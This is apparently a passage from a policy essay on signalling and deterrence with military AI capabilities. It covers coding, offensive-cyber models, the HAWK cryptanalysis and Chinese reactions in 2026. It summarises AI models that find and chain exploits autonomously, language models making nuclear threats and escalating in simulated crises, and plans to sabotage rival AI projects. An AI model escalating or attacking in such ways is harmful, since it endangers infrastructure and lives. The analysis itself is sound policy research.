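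A company also does not speak for its government. Lonergan notes that private firms are developing the most advanced AI and may not share their governments' interests, so governments that want to deter with AI will depend on the firms' cooperation. This mainly affects *r*, the chance that the capability will be used if the rival refuses, because the government might not control the model or want to attack with it. It has little bearing on whether the capability exists, since a power grid that a company's model can break into is vulnerable whoever owns the model.

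The problem is smaller for China. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and must assist it on request, so a demonstration by one of them is better evidence of what Beijing could do. An American administration could reduce the doubt by repeating a company's claim and explaining what it means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make commitments about AI more credible. It also warns that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to assess a technology.

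### Sorting capabilities by what outsiders can check

A demonstration has to convince the rival and still leave the owner able to threaten enough harm. The table therefore sorts seven capabilities by how well an outsider can check the output and how quickly the capability loses its effect once shown.

| Capability | What an outsider can check | What remains in doubt | How fast showing spoils it | Can a demonstration convince? |
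|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking | The answer itself | The method and its cost | Slowly, because replacing encryption takes years | Yes |
| Finding software flaws | Whether each flaw is real | How many others the owner has, and whether they work against live defences | Within days for a flaw, more slowly for the system that finds them | Yes, if the owner has flaws to spare |
| Autonomous weapons | Hits and misses on a test range | Performance against an enemy that adapts, and the number of weapons | Over months or years, as rivals study the tactics | Partly |
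| Command support | Results of war games | Whether the advice would be as good in a real war | Quickly, if the rival learns what data to falsify | Only weakly |
| Influence operations | Effects on volunteers in a controlled trial | Effects on a real public | Quickly, once people know the source | Only weakly |
| AI-accelerated weapons research | Finished weapons and solved problems | How much AI sped up the work, and what will come next | It depends on the weapon | Only through its products |
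| General strategic superiority | Scores on shared tests | How scores translate into power, and what the rival is hiding | Within months, as others catch up | No |

Code-breaking is the clearest exception to the claim that AI capabilities cannot be signalled, because its output is easy to check and loses value slowly once revealed. The flaws an AI finds are as easy to check but lose value much faster, so a demonstration suits an owner that can quickly find more.

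### Weapons that move and software that advises

Autonomous weapons are visible, so observers at a test range can watch a swarm of drones and count its hits. But they cannot see whether software is in control. A hidden operator might be steering the drones, or the programmers might have known where the targets would be. Observers could rule out most such tricks by jamming the radio links and moving the targets after launch. They would still learn little about how the drones would perform against an enemy that uses decoys and changes its tactics. The owner might also have made the targets unusually easy to see, as in the Homing Overlay tests. A rival that watches the test can also begin to prepare decoys.

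Making a weapon autonomous may also change how a rival that already believes in the weapon reacts to it. Lonergan argues that autonomy may make a threat more credible, but may destroy any reassurance if the owner cannot easily call the system back, or if the rival is unsure whether it can. Lonergan offers these effects as plausible propositions for others to test, and expects them to vary with the type of military AI. In the yielding rule, autonomy can raise *r*, but it can also raise *a*, the chance that the owner's forces will attack even if the rival complies. Suppose it raises *r* from 80 to 100 per cent and *a* from zero to 30 per cent. The difference, *r* minus *a*, falls from 80 to 70 points, so the weapon puts less pressure on the rival.

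Command-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions, are harder to show because good advice leaves little visible evidence. Darek Saunders of the European Border and Coast Guard Agency told Wilner and colleagues that people caught by the authorities cannot tell whether AI, good intelligence or bad luck led to their capture. An army that keeps losing battles would have the same difficulty. The owner could invite the rival's officers to play war games against its system. If the system won nearly all of them, the officers would have some reason to worry, but a war game, unlike a real war, has clear rules and known forces. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom Lonergan cites, expect AI to help armies more with planning and logistics than with judgement in the confusion of war.

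The officers would also learn from the games how the system responds to different information, which they could use to deceive it in a war, as the smugglers did with false phone data. A foresight study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked for such weaknesses in both decision-support systems and autonomous platforms. Inspection might be an alternative to a display. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that states agree to share model weights, code, training data and logs, while protecting what each needs to keep secret. But a state that shared all this would show its rival even more about how to deceive the system.

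### Effects that nobody can trace

Hickey lists disinformation campaigns among the military uses of AI. The owner of such an AI could hire an independent research group to recruit volunteers, show half of them messages written by the AI and measure whether the messages changed their minds. The trial might show that the messages persuade people who have agreed to read them, but it would not show that they could swing an election, where people ignore most messages and hear replies to the rest.

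To show more, the owner would have to influence the rival's own citizens, which is close to using the capability. Even then the evidence might be poor, because a five-point fall in support for a war might result from the campaign, the casualties or the price of bread. The owner could reduce the doubt by telling the rival's government in advance which false story would spread and when. But the government could then expose the story, and its citizens would be less likely to believe the next one.

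Weapons research is easier to show once it has produced a weapon, because the rival can judge the weapon by ordinary means without knowing whether AI helped to design it. It is harder to show that AI has sped up the research so much that more weapons will soon follow. METR investigated a similar claim about AI research when Anthropic gave METR's staff deep access to the company. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

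According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration in AI progress was clear only when the evidence included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had continued at its old pace after one large jump. The investigation also surprised METR's staff, who had not expected much acceleration. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. A weapons laboratory would have even more to redact. It could instead show its speed by unveiling several unrelated weapons within a year, but it would have to build them all first.

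### Superiority has no test

The largest claim an owner might make is that AI has given it a general advantage that no rival can resist. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. An owner could show parts of such a capability, for example by revealing the positions of all the rival's submarines at once, as in Lewis's imagined demonstration with sonar buoys. But it could not show that it would destroy them all before any could fire, and a single surviving submarine might be enough to deter the owner from attacking.

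Superiority also depends on what rivals have, which the owner of an AI capability cannot show. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says China has models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a future Chinese model that stays inside laboratories and ministries, known to the outside world only through rumours. An American demonstration might not impress a government that had such a model, and the US government would not know why.

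Scores on shared tests do not solve this. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, OpenAI's models rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, a model is unlikely to score much above 93 per cent without cheating. Two models near that limit may differ greatly in ability and still score almost the same. Newer tests leave more room for improvement, but no score measures how many submarines a navy could find.

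*Demonstrating Restraint* uses formal models to study how a state on course for a decisive advantage can signal beforehand that it will not abuse its position, so that its rival does not attack to stop it from gaining that advantage. The models assume that the state is on this course and that the rival fears it, but a real government that wanted its rival to yield to such an advantage would first have to convince the rival that the advantage existed.

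Without a test, fear can shape what people believe about a rival's capabilities. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Chinese models have consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. Some suspect a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. Qian thinks anxiety about losing leads people to overreact to selective evidence, for example by mistaking an ambitious Chinese plan for an achievement. A state may therefore persuade a frightened rival that it is ahead without proving it, and may also fail to correct that belief when it is false.

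## How rivals responded to the AI capabilities announced in 2026

American AI companies announced three striking capabilities in 2026. In April Anthropic described Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. In July the company published an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The companies made no threats or demands of China or any other rival, and each time they wanted people to fix the weaknesses. The three cases are therefore good evidence about what makes people believe in an AI capability, but poor evidence about whether a government that believes in one will give way.

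### The launch of Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic kept the model off general sale but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

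Outsiders could check three of the findings in detail, because the software's maintainers had already patched them. The first was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The third was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine.

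Any competent programmer could compare the code before and after each patch. The age of the flaws was also persuasive, since many people and testing tools had searched the same code and missed them. But three flaws were not enough to establish that there were thousands more, and for some of the other flaws Anthropic published only hash commitments. Nor could anyone tell from the patches how much of the work the model had done alone.

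The obvious reason for doubt was commercial, since describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity for a company's other models. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. Anthropic also had a political interest. In its announcement, it argued that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, which a reader in Beijing could easily have taken for lobbying.

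Anthropic might have exaggerated for these reasons, but an exaggeration would not have lasted long. About fifty organisations, including some of Anthropic's competitors, had the model or would soon have it, and could test it themselves. They also had some reason to be polite, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. The software developer Simon Willison had no such access to protect, and he judged the restrictions justified on the day of the launch (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

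Britain's AI Security Institute provided better evidence in a test where Mythos took over the institute's simulated corporate network. The three patched flaws could not have shown that the model was able to do this. The result supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance, but did not show how it would fare against a well-guarded target.

Another reason for scepticism was that the expected wave of attacks was slow to arrive. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months. Three months later, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but nobody had observed a matching rise in cyberattacks, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Attacks would also be slow to rise if defenders had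 received the best tools first, so the delay is stronger evidence against predictions of immediate havoc than against the claims about Mythos.

### Washington's change of mind

The Los Angeles Times attributed the talks that the American and Chinese governments discussed in May to shared alarm over Mythos. President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had already seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI when American and Chinese leaders met in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Trump administration had shown little interest, so the clearest change of mind after the launch was in the United States, where Mythos was built.

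American officials also had better evidence than the public. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them since before the launch. The Five Eyes warning may have drawn on such briefings, but CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* noted that the agencies cited no secret sources.

In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign entity. Anthropic temporarily switched both off. The order suggests that the government did not regard Mythos as a marketing exercise, since it would then have had little reason to restrict the model's successors. But the evidence is ambiguous, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the safeguards Anthropic demanded on military use of its models, and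 had banned federal agencies from using them.

Alarm about AI capabilities did not lead Washington to slow their development. In September President Trump called efforts to have his administration restrain AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). An administration that thinks AI models are powerful weapons has as much reason to want more of them as to control who gets them.

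### What Chinese officials seem to have believed

China could not test Mythos in the ordinary way because Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, and the launch partners were nearly all American. Chinese officials' views have to be pieced together from published articles, comments by anonymous officials, and reports from foreigners who talk to Chinese specialists.

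Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May that many Chinese technologists "were impressed by the [Mythos] model to the point of despair". He added that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained of a shortage of computing power even before Mythos, and that some had said they might never catch up. The launch may therefore have deepened existing pessimism. Remler was also arguing that Washington should bargain hard, which gave him a reason to stress that pessimism.

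In August, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing feared someone might use Mythos as an offensive weapon against China (*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, The Business Times). The officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. They were not preparing any immediate action against American AI companies, but they were drawing up responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington took measures against Chinese ones. Fear that officials express in private is usually more informative than a public speech, but these sources were speaking to a foreign news agency a few weeks before a summit. They may have wanted Washington to know that Beijing was worried, or to put access to the models on the agenda.

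The most senior statement came on 13 September from Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, writing in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws rapidly and in bulk, link them into attacks and complete complex intrusions automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

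Chen's restraint on that last point makes the article more credible as an assessment, since an official who wanted only to inflame opinion could have hinted at an attack. But hacking was one of the six risks he listed. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours, and he also criticised foreign export controls and closed models. A security minister has reasons to stress foreign threats whatever he privately thinks of them. Suppose a minister who believed in Mythos's abilities would publish such an article 60 per cent of the time, and one who doubted them would do so 40 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an observer who was 50 per cent sure beforehand that Chen believed what he wrote should now be only 60 per cent sure.

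The three kinds of evidence come from different people with different motives, so together they make it likely that senior Chinese officials took American hacking models seriously by the autumn. They do not show that the launch persuaded those officials, because China's government may have had evidence of its own. That same month Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. American agencies also accused Chinese developers of training their models on the answers of Claude and GPT, a practice known as distillation. If the accusation was true, those developers had been studying American models closely for months, and Beijing could have learned more from the developers than from any press release.

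### Belief without concession

Chinese policy changed in 2026, mostly in ways that would protect China from powerful models, whoever built them. Officials discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to limit the risks of increasingly capable Chinese systems, according to The Business Times. A social media account that often signals official thinking proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access to each depending on how dangerous it was. The day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration issued a new version of its guidance on AI risks. NDTV's *Explained* traces the regulator's concern about AI escaping human control back to September 2024, well before Mythos, so the new guidance continued an existing policy.

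The United States had not asked for any of this, so none of it was a concession to Washington. China resisted the demands that the United States did make that year. When the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over the alleged theft of American companies' technology, China's Commerce Ministry warned that it would take "all necessary measures". In September the ministry dismissed the accusations of distillation as groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

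Beijing was no more receptive when a company made the request. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, with China's cooperation, while the United States kept its restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out that it was hard for Beijing to see what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that was also restricting its access to computing power.

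China thus showed signs of believing in the capability in the same months, and sometimes the same week, as it refused American requests. The belief may still have affected its willingness to yield. Nobody had threatened to use Mythos against China if it refused, so in the terms of the yielding rule, refusing did not obviously raise the chance of harm. Beijing may also have held back in ways outsiders cannot see, for instance by cancelling a cyber operation for fear of retaliation with an American model.

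### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody had altered it. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, to find signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had developed with one researcher. The research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and cost about $100,000 in computing.

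The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so a key with 128 bits of strength should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. After the attack it takes about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic's article on the factoring of RSA-896. They knew the scheme best and had the most to lose from admitting that it was broken, so their quick agreement is stronger evidence than an endorsement from a cryptographer with nothing at stake. They also did not have to trust Anthropic, because they could run the attack themselves.

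Of the year's three announcements, the one about HAWK brought the fastest and most complete change of behaviour. It is limited evidence about coercion, though, because the designers lost little by withdrawing HAWK from the competition. No bank or government depended on it, and it was worthless once everyone knew how to attack it. A government asked to give up a working weapons programme would be losing something it could still use.

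Publication also made the attack useless as a threat, because nobody will use the scheme it breaks. But there was still evidence that an AI model could help find a weakness experts had missed, which gave people a reason to take the next such claim seriously even without proof.

### A warning without a proof

The next claim reached the American government long before the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, took this seriously enough that the administration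 asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China would steal it.

On 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography already in use. They added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or reveal exactly when they had made the discoveries.

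The table sets out what the main parties had to go on and how they reacted.

| Who | Evidence they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own findings | Brought forward the replacement of their encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027 |
| NSA | Private disclosures from the companies | Urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their own replacement immediately |
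| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | A report from its American partner through classified channels | Confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and kept its existing timetable |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A briefing | Joined seven other technology companies in backing the American guidance |
| *Global Times* | Public statements | Called for stronger Chinese AI models |

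### Why people believed it

Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals whose chief executives rarely issue joint statements, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). If one had invented its discovery, the other would have been well placed to expose it. Their agreement is weaker evidence, however, if both might have exaggerated for the same reason. Suppose each company's claim has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two claims are independent, the combined ratio is 9, which raises a sceptic's belief from 20 to 69 per cent. If the companies would only ever bluff together, the second claim adds nothing, and the belief rises only to 43 per cent. Both companies had investors to impress, so the right figure is probably between the two.

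Confirmation from the NSA was stronger evidence. The agency employs mathematicians who could judge the findings, and the companies could show it the full details because it was not their rival. It had one motive to exaggerate, since it had wanted organisations to replace their old encryption for years. But a public warning also encourages foreign governments to replace encryption that the NSA might otherwise learn to read. The *New York Times* and VandeHei also both reported that the NSA privately asked the companies to stop their research, whereas an agency that only wanted to frighten organisations into replacing their encryption would have welcomed more discoveries.

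The NCSC's confirmation was less independent than it looked. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He was still willing to stake the agency's reputation on calling the discovery "valid". The agency also drew a calmer conclusion than its American partner. It kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse said the news fell within the scenarios it had been considering, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

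Moving the companies' own systems to new encryption by mid-2027 is a costly signal because it takes engineers away from other work. Both companies would have had to make the move eventually, so the sacrifice is in doing it sooner. A company that had found nothing would gain less from hurrying. The move is also easier to check than the discovery, because anyone who connects to a company's servers can see which encryption they offer, but in December it was still only a promise.

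Together these signals made it very likely that the weaknesses existed, but gave much less idea of how bad they were. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Gongora, in *Digital security*), but the *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048. The NSA's guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change (Matishak and Martin 2026, in *Feds*). This would be odd advice if the agency thought RSA was close to collapse, though it might give the same advice to hide the extent of the problem.

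The papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November describe a theoretical attack, using a quantum computer, on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Because the method was public, outsiders could work out how little danger it posed. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, explained in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. By contrast, the companies withheld the methods behind the December findings, which convinced people that there was a threat but left everyone outside the small group with access to guess its size.

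### The view from China

The news reached Chinese readers with the same mixture of reassurance and alarm. Within hours of the joint statement, 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026) relayed the companies' assurance that the public was in no immediate danger. It also repeated a reply that Prince had since deleted. When asked whether someone had broken RSA-2048, he had said there were worse things.

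Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert* accepted that the weaknesses existed but stressed that nobody had broken a widely used algorithm. It quoted Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who said at an AI company's open day in Shanghai that people could see cracks in the wall but would not see it come down any time soon. The newspaper worried most about dependence on foreign models. If only a handful of them can find such flaws, it argued, other countries decide when China can start to defend itself. It proposed building Chinese models good enough to find and repair weaknesses first.

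Chinese researchers could already point to some success. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that on 30 November a team from universities in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies designed to protect data against future computers. The team published before the joint statement, so it was not responding to it. Flaws in particular products are also usually less serious than flaws in the mathematics. Chen said that Chinese models still lagged in finding bugs in mature software, an admission that may be honest but also helps the case for spending more on them.

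These are the views of a newspaper and an engineer, and the Chinese government may know much more. Its own cryptographers may have found the same weaknesses, and it may have learned something by spying on the American laboratories, as American officials feared. If it already knew about the weaknesses, it learned from the announcement mainly that the Americans knew too and had begun replacing the encryption it might have hoped to break.

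## Why a believed capability may still fail to deter

China's refusals in 2026 were a weak test of whether belief in a capability is enough to change a rival's conduct, because China faced no threat. But a rival that faces a clear threat may also refuse, even if it is certain that the capability's owner can carry out the threat.

Under the yielding rule, the rival complies only if *p* × *D* × (*r* − *a*) is greater than *C*. As in the earlier worked example, the threatened harm (*D*) is 50 and the loss from complying (*C*) is 30. If the owner is 90 per cent likely to strike a rival that refuses (*r*) and 30 per cent likely to strike one that complies (*a*), complying lowers the chance of harm by only 60 percentage points. Even if the rival is completely sure of the capability (*p* = 1), that reduction is worth 30, which only equals the loss from complying. The rival therefore refuses, and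 a better demonstration would not change its decision.

| What the rival expects of the owner | *r* | *a* | Harm avoided by complying, if the rival is certain | Belief needed to make it comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It may hold back if refused, and may strike anyway | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 | Even certainty is not enough |
| It will strike if refused, and may strike anyway | 1 | 0.3 | 35 | 86% |
| It may hold back if refused, and will spare a rival that complies | 0.9 | 0 | 45 | 67% |
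| It will strike if refused, and will spare a rival that complies | 1 | 0 | 50 | 60% |

The demonstration in the earlier example raised the rival's belief to 69 per cent. That would be enough if the owner could convince the rival that compliance would keep it safe, but not if the owner could only prove that it was willing to strike. Reassurance helps more than proof of resolve here because the rival hardly doubts that the owner would strike. If the rival thought the owner only 50 per cent likely to strike, complying could never save it more than 25, and even perfect reassurance would not be enough.

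### Doubts about resolve

A nuclear-armed rival that believes a state has an AI capability still has good reason to expect that state to hold back. Fearon considers the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection. He expects AGI to give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state. The owner could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the target could use decoys, move its launchers and keep its command systems off networks. As long as some of its weapons would survive, the target could answer a threat to anything it values highly by raising the risk of nuclear war.

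Fearon thinks AGI could help a state seize or defend marginal territory. A believed capability may therefore win small concessions from a nuclear power but not large ones, because the nuclear power would be more willing to risk nuclear war to keep something vital than the state with AGI would be to take it.

Language models have run into the same problem in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament between models including Claude and GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats, and after 18 per cent of those that crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through, and a strong arsenal achieved little by itself. Some opponents escalated because they expected GPT-5.2 not to respond aggressively.

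Governments may be more cautious than language models because their citizens' lives are at stake. But if governments do judge resolve mainly by past action, an owner may have to use a capability against someone before its threats work, and the demonstration was meant to avoid that.

### Promises that may not last

A more impressive capability makes it harder to reassure a rival, because the owner has more to gain by breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine an extreme case in which AI is about to give the United States an overwhelming advantage.

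The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that American intentions might change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones. Even a rival that correctly judges today's president to be peaceful has to worry about what a later government would do.

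Iran's experience shows why a rival might doubt American promises. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and in 2025 it bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had gone beyond the agreed limits by then, so the bombing was not a punishment for complying. But other governments could still conclude that a new president may not keep a predecessor's promises.

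A restrained American government cannot prove its restraint by spending money on goodwill. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 40 to any American government, and that an aggressive government would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would pay up to 40 for a signal that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 140, so it could copy any signal the restrained one would pay for. Public promises are not much better, since voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and profited by it.

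Patell and Guest put more hope in arrangements that would make breaking the promise costly or difficult:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.
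- **Limits on the AI systems.** Developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But they cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret model lacked the rule.
- **Limits on the government.** Congress would gain more control over first strikes and covert action, and presidents would appoint officials with a record of restraint.
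- **Active shields.** Engineers would build weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. This depends on technology that does not yet exist.

Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon wrote special rules for AI-designed weapons, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were coming soon. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine any earlier promise that would bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. But he adds that even then, subduing China might not be worth it.

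Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would abuse that advantage. Modest assurances might be enough to keep such a rival from attacking. But a successful demonstration of capability removes some of that uncertainty.

### When a show of strength provokes an attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is, the rival sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and then a 50 per cent chance that the United States will use it to destroy the rival. The rival's overall risk of destruction is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. If the rival values its survival at 100, and a preventive war would be sure to succeed but reduce that value by 20, it should attack only when the risk is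 above 20 per cent.

A demonstration then convinces the rival that the United States will win the race if anyone can, raising its estimate from 60 per cent to 100. The overall risk rises to 25 per cent, so the rival attacks. To prevent the attack, the United States would have to lower the rival's estimate of American aggression from 50 per cent to below 40.

Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shares Guest's concern that a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could cause a preventive attack. But he notes that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal the results and put them to better use. A demonstration would give a government with that plan a reason to spy more rather than attack.

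Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. If so, the danger may come after a rival responds to a demonstration by building its own version, because the state that gave the demonstration may then be tempted to destroy the rival's version.

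*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that an AGI race is less stable than a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the attempt plus the expected cost of retaliation. If the attempt costs 10, retaliation for a failed strike costs 1,000 and the chance of success is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the threshold falls to about 122. In the model's AGI race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, so the threat of retaliation does not deter either side. Fearon rejects this assumption because he expects the loser to keep a usable nuclear force, and the model's conclusion depends on it.

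Some researchers at RAND instead propose making a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make American AI development resilient enough to discourage attacks on it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience lowers *D* in the yielding rule. A country that could survive the worst its rival might do has less reason to attack first, but also less reason to give in to threats.

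### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that fear of a rival's AI could keep the peace. They expect a state that builds superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, either to dominate its rivals or to lose control of the system. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so the rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this will not try to race ahead. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

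Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues consider data centres hard to protect. They estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend agreeing on the steps in advance, putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

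Under MAIM, showing a capability could trigger sabotage. The threat of sabotage is also a capability signal, and like any other it can fail if the rival doubts that the threatening state would act on it, or doubts that the state would hold back if the rival complied.

Critics doubt that anyone could say clearly when a project has gone too far. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a missile launch is unmistakable, while a state can advance its AI in steps too small to justify an attack. In reply, a defender of MAIM proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, objects that this line is so close to superintelligence that a rival might have too little time to notice and respond. In its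 work at Anthropic, METR found an acceleration that was clear only when it counted unreleased models, which supports the objection.

MIRI also finds the inspection proposal circular. A state is supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat. This adds to the observability problem that AI Frontiers described.

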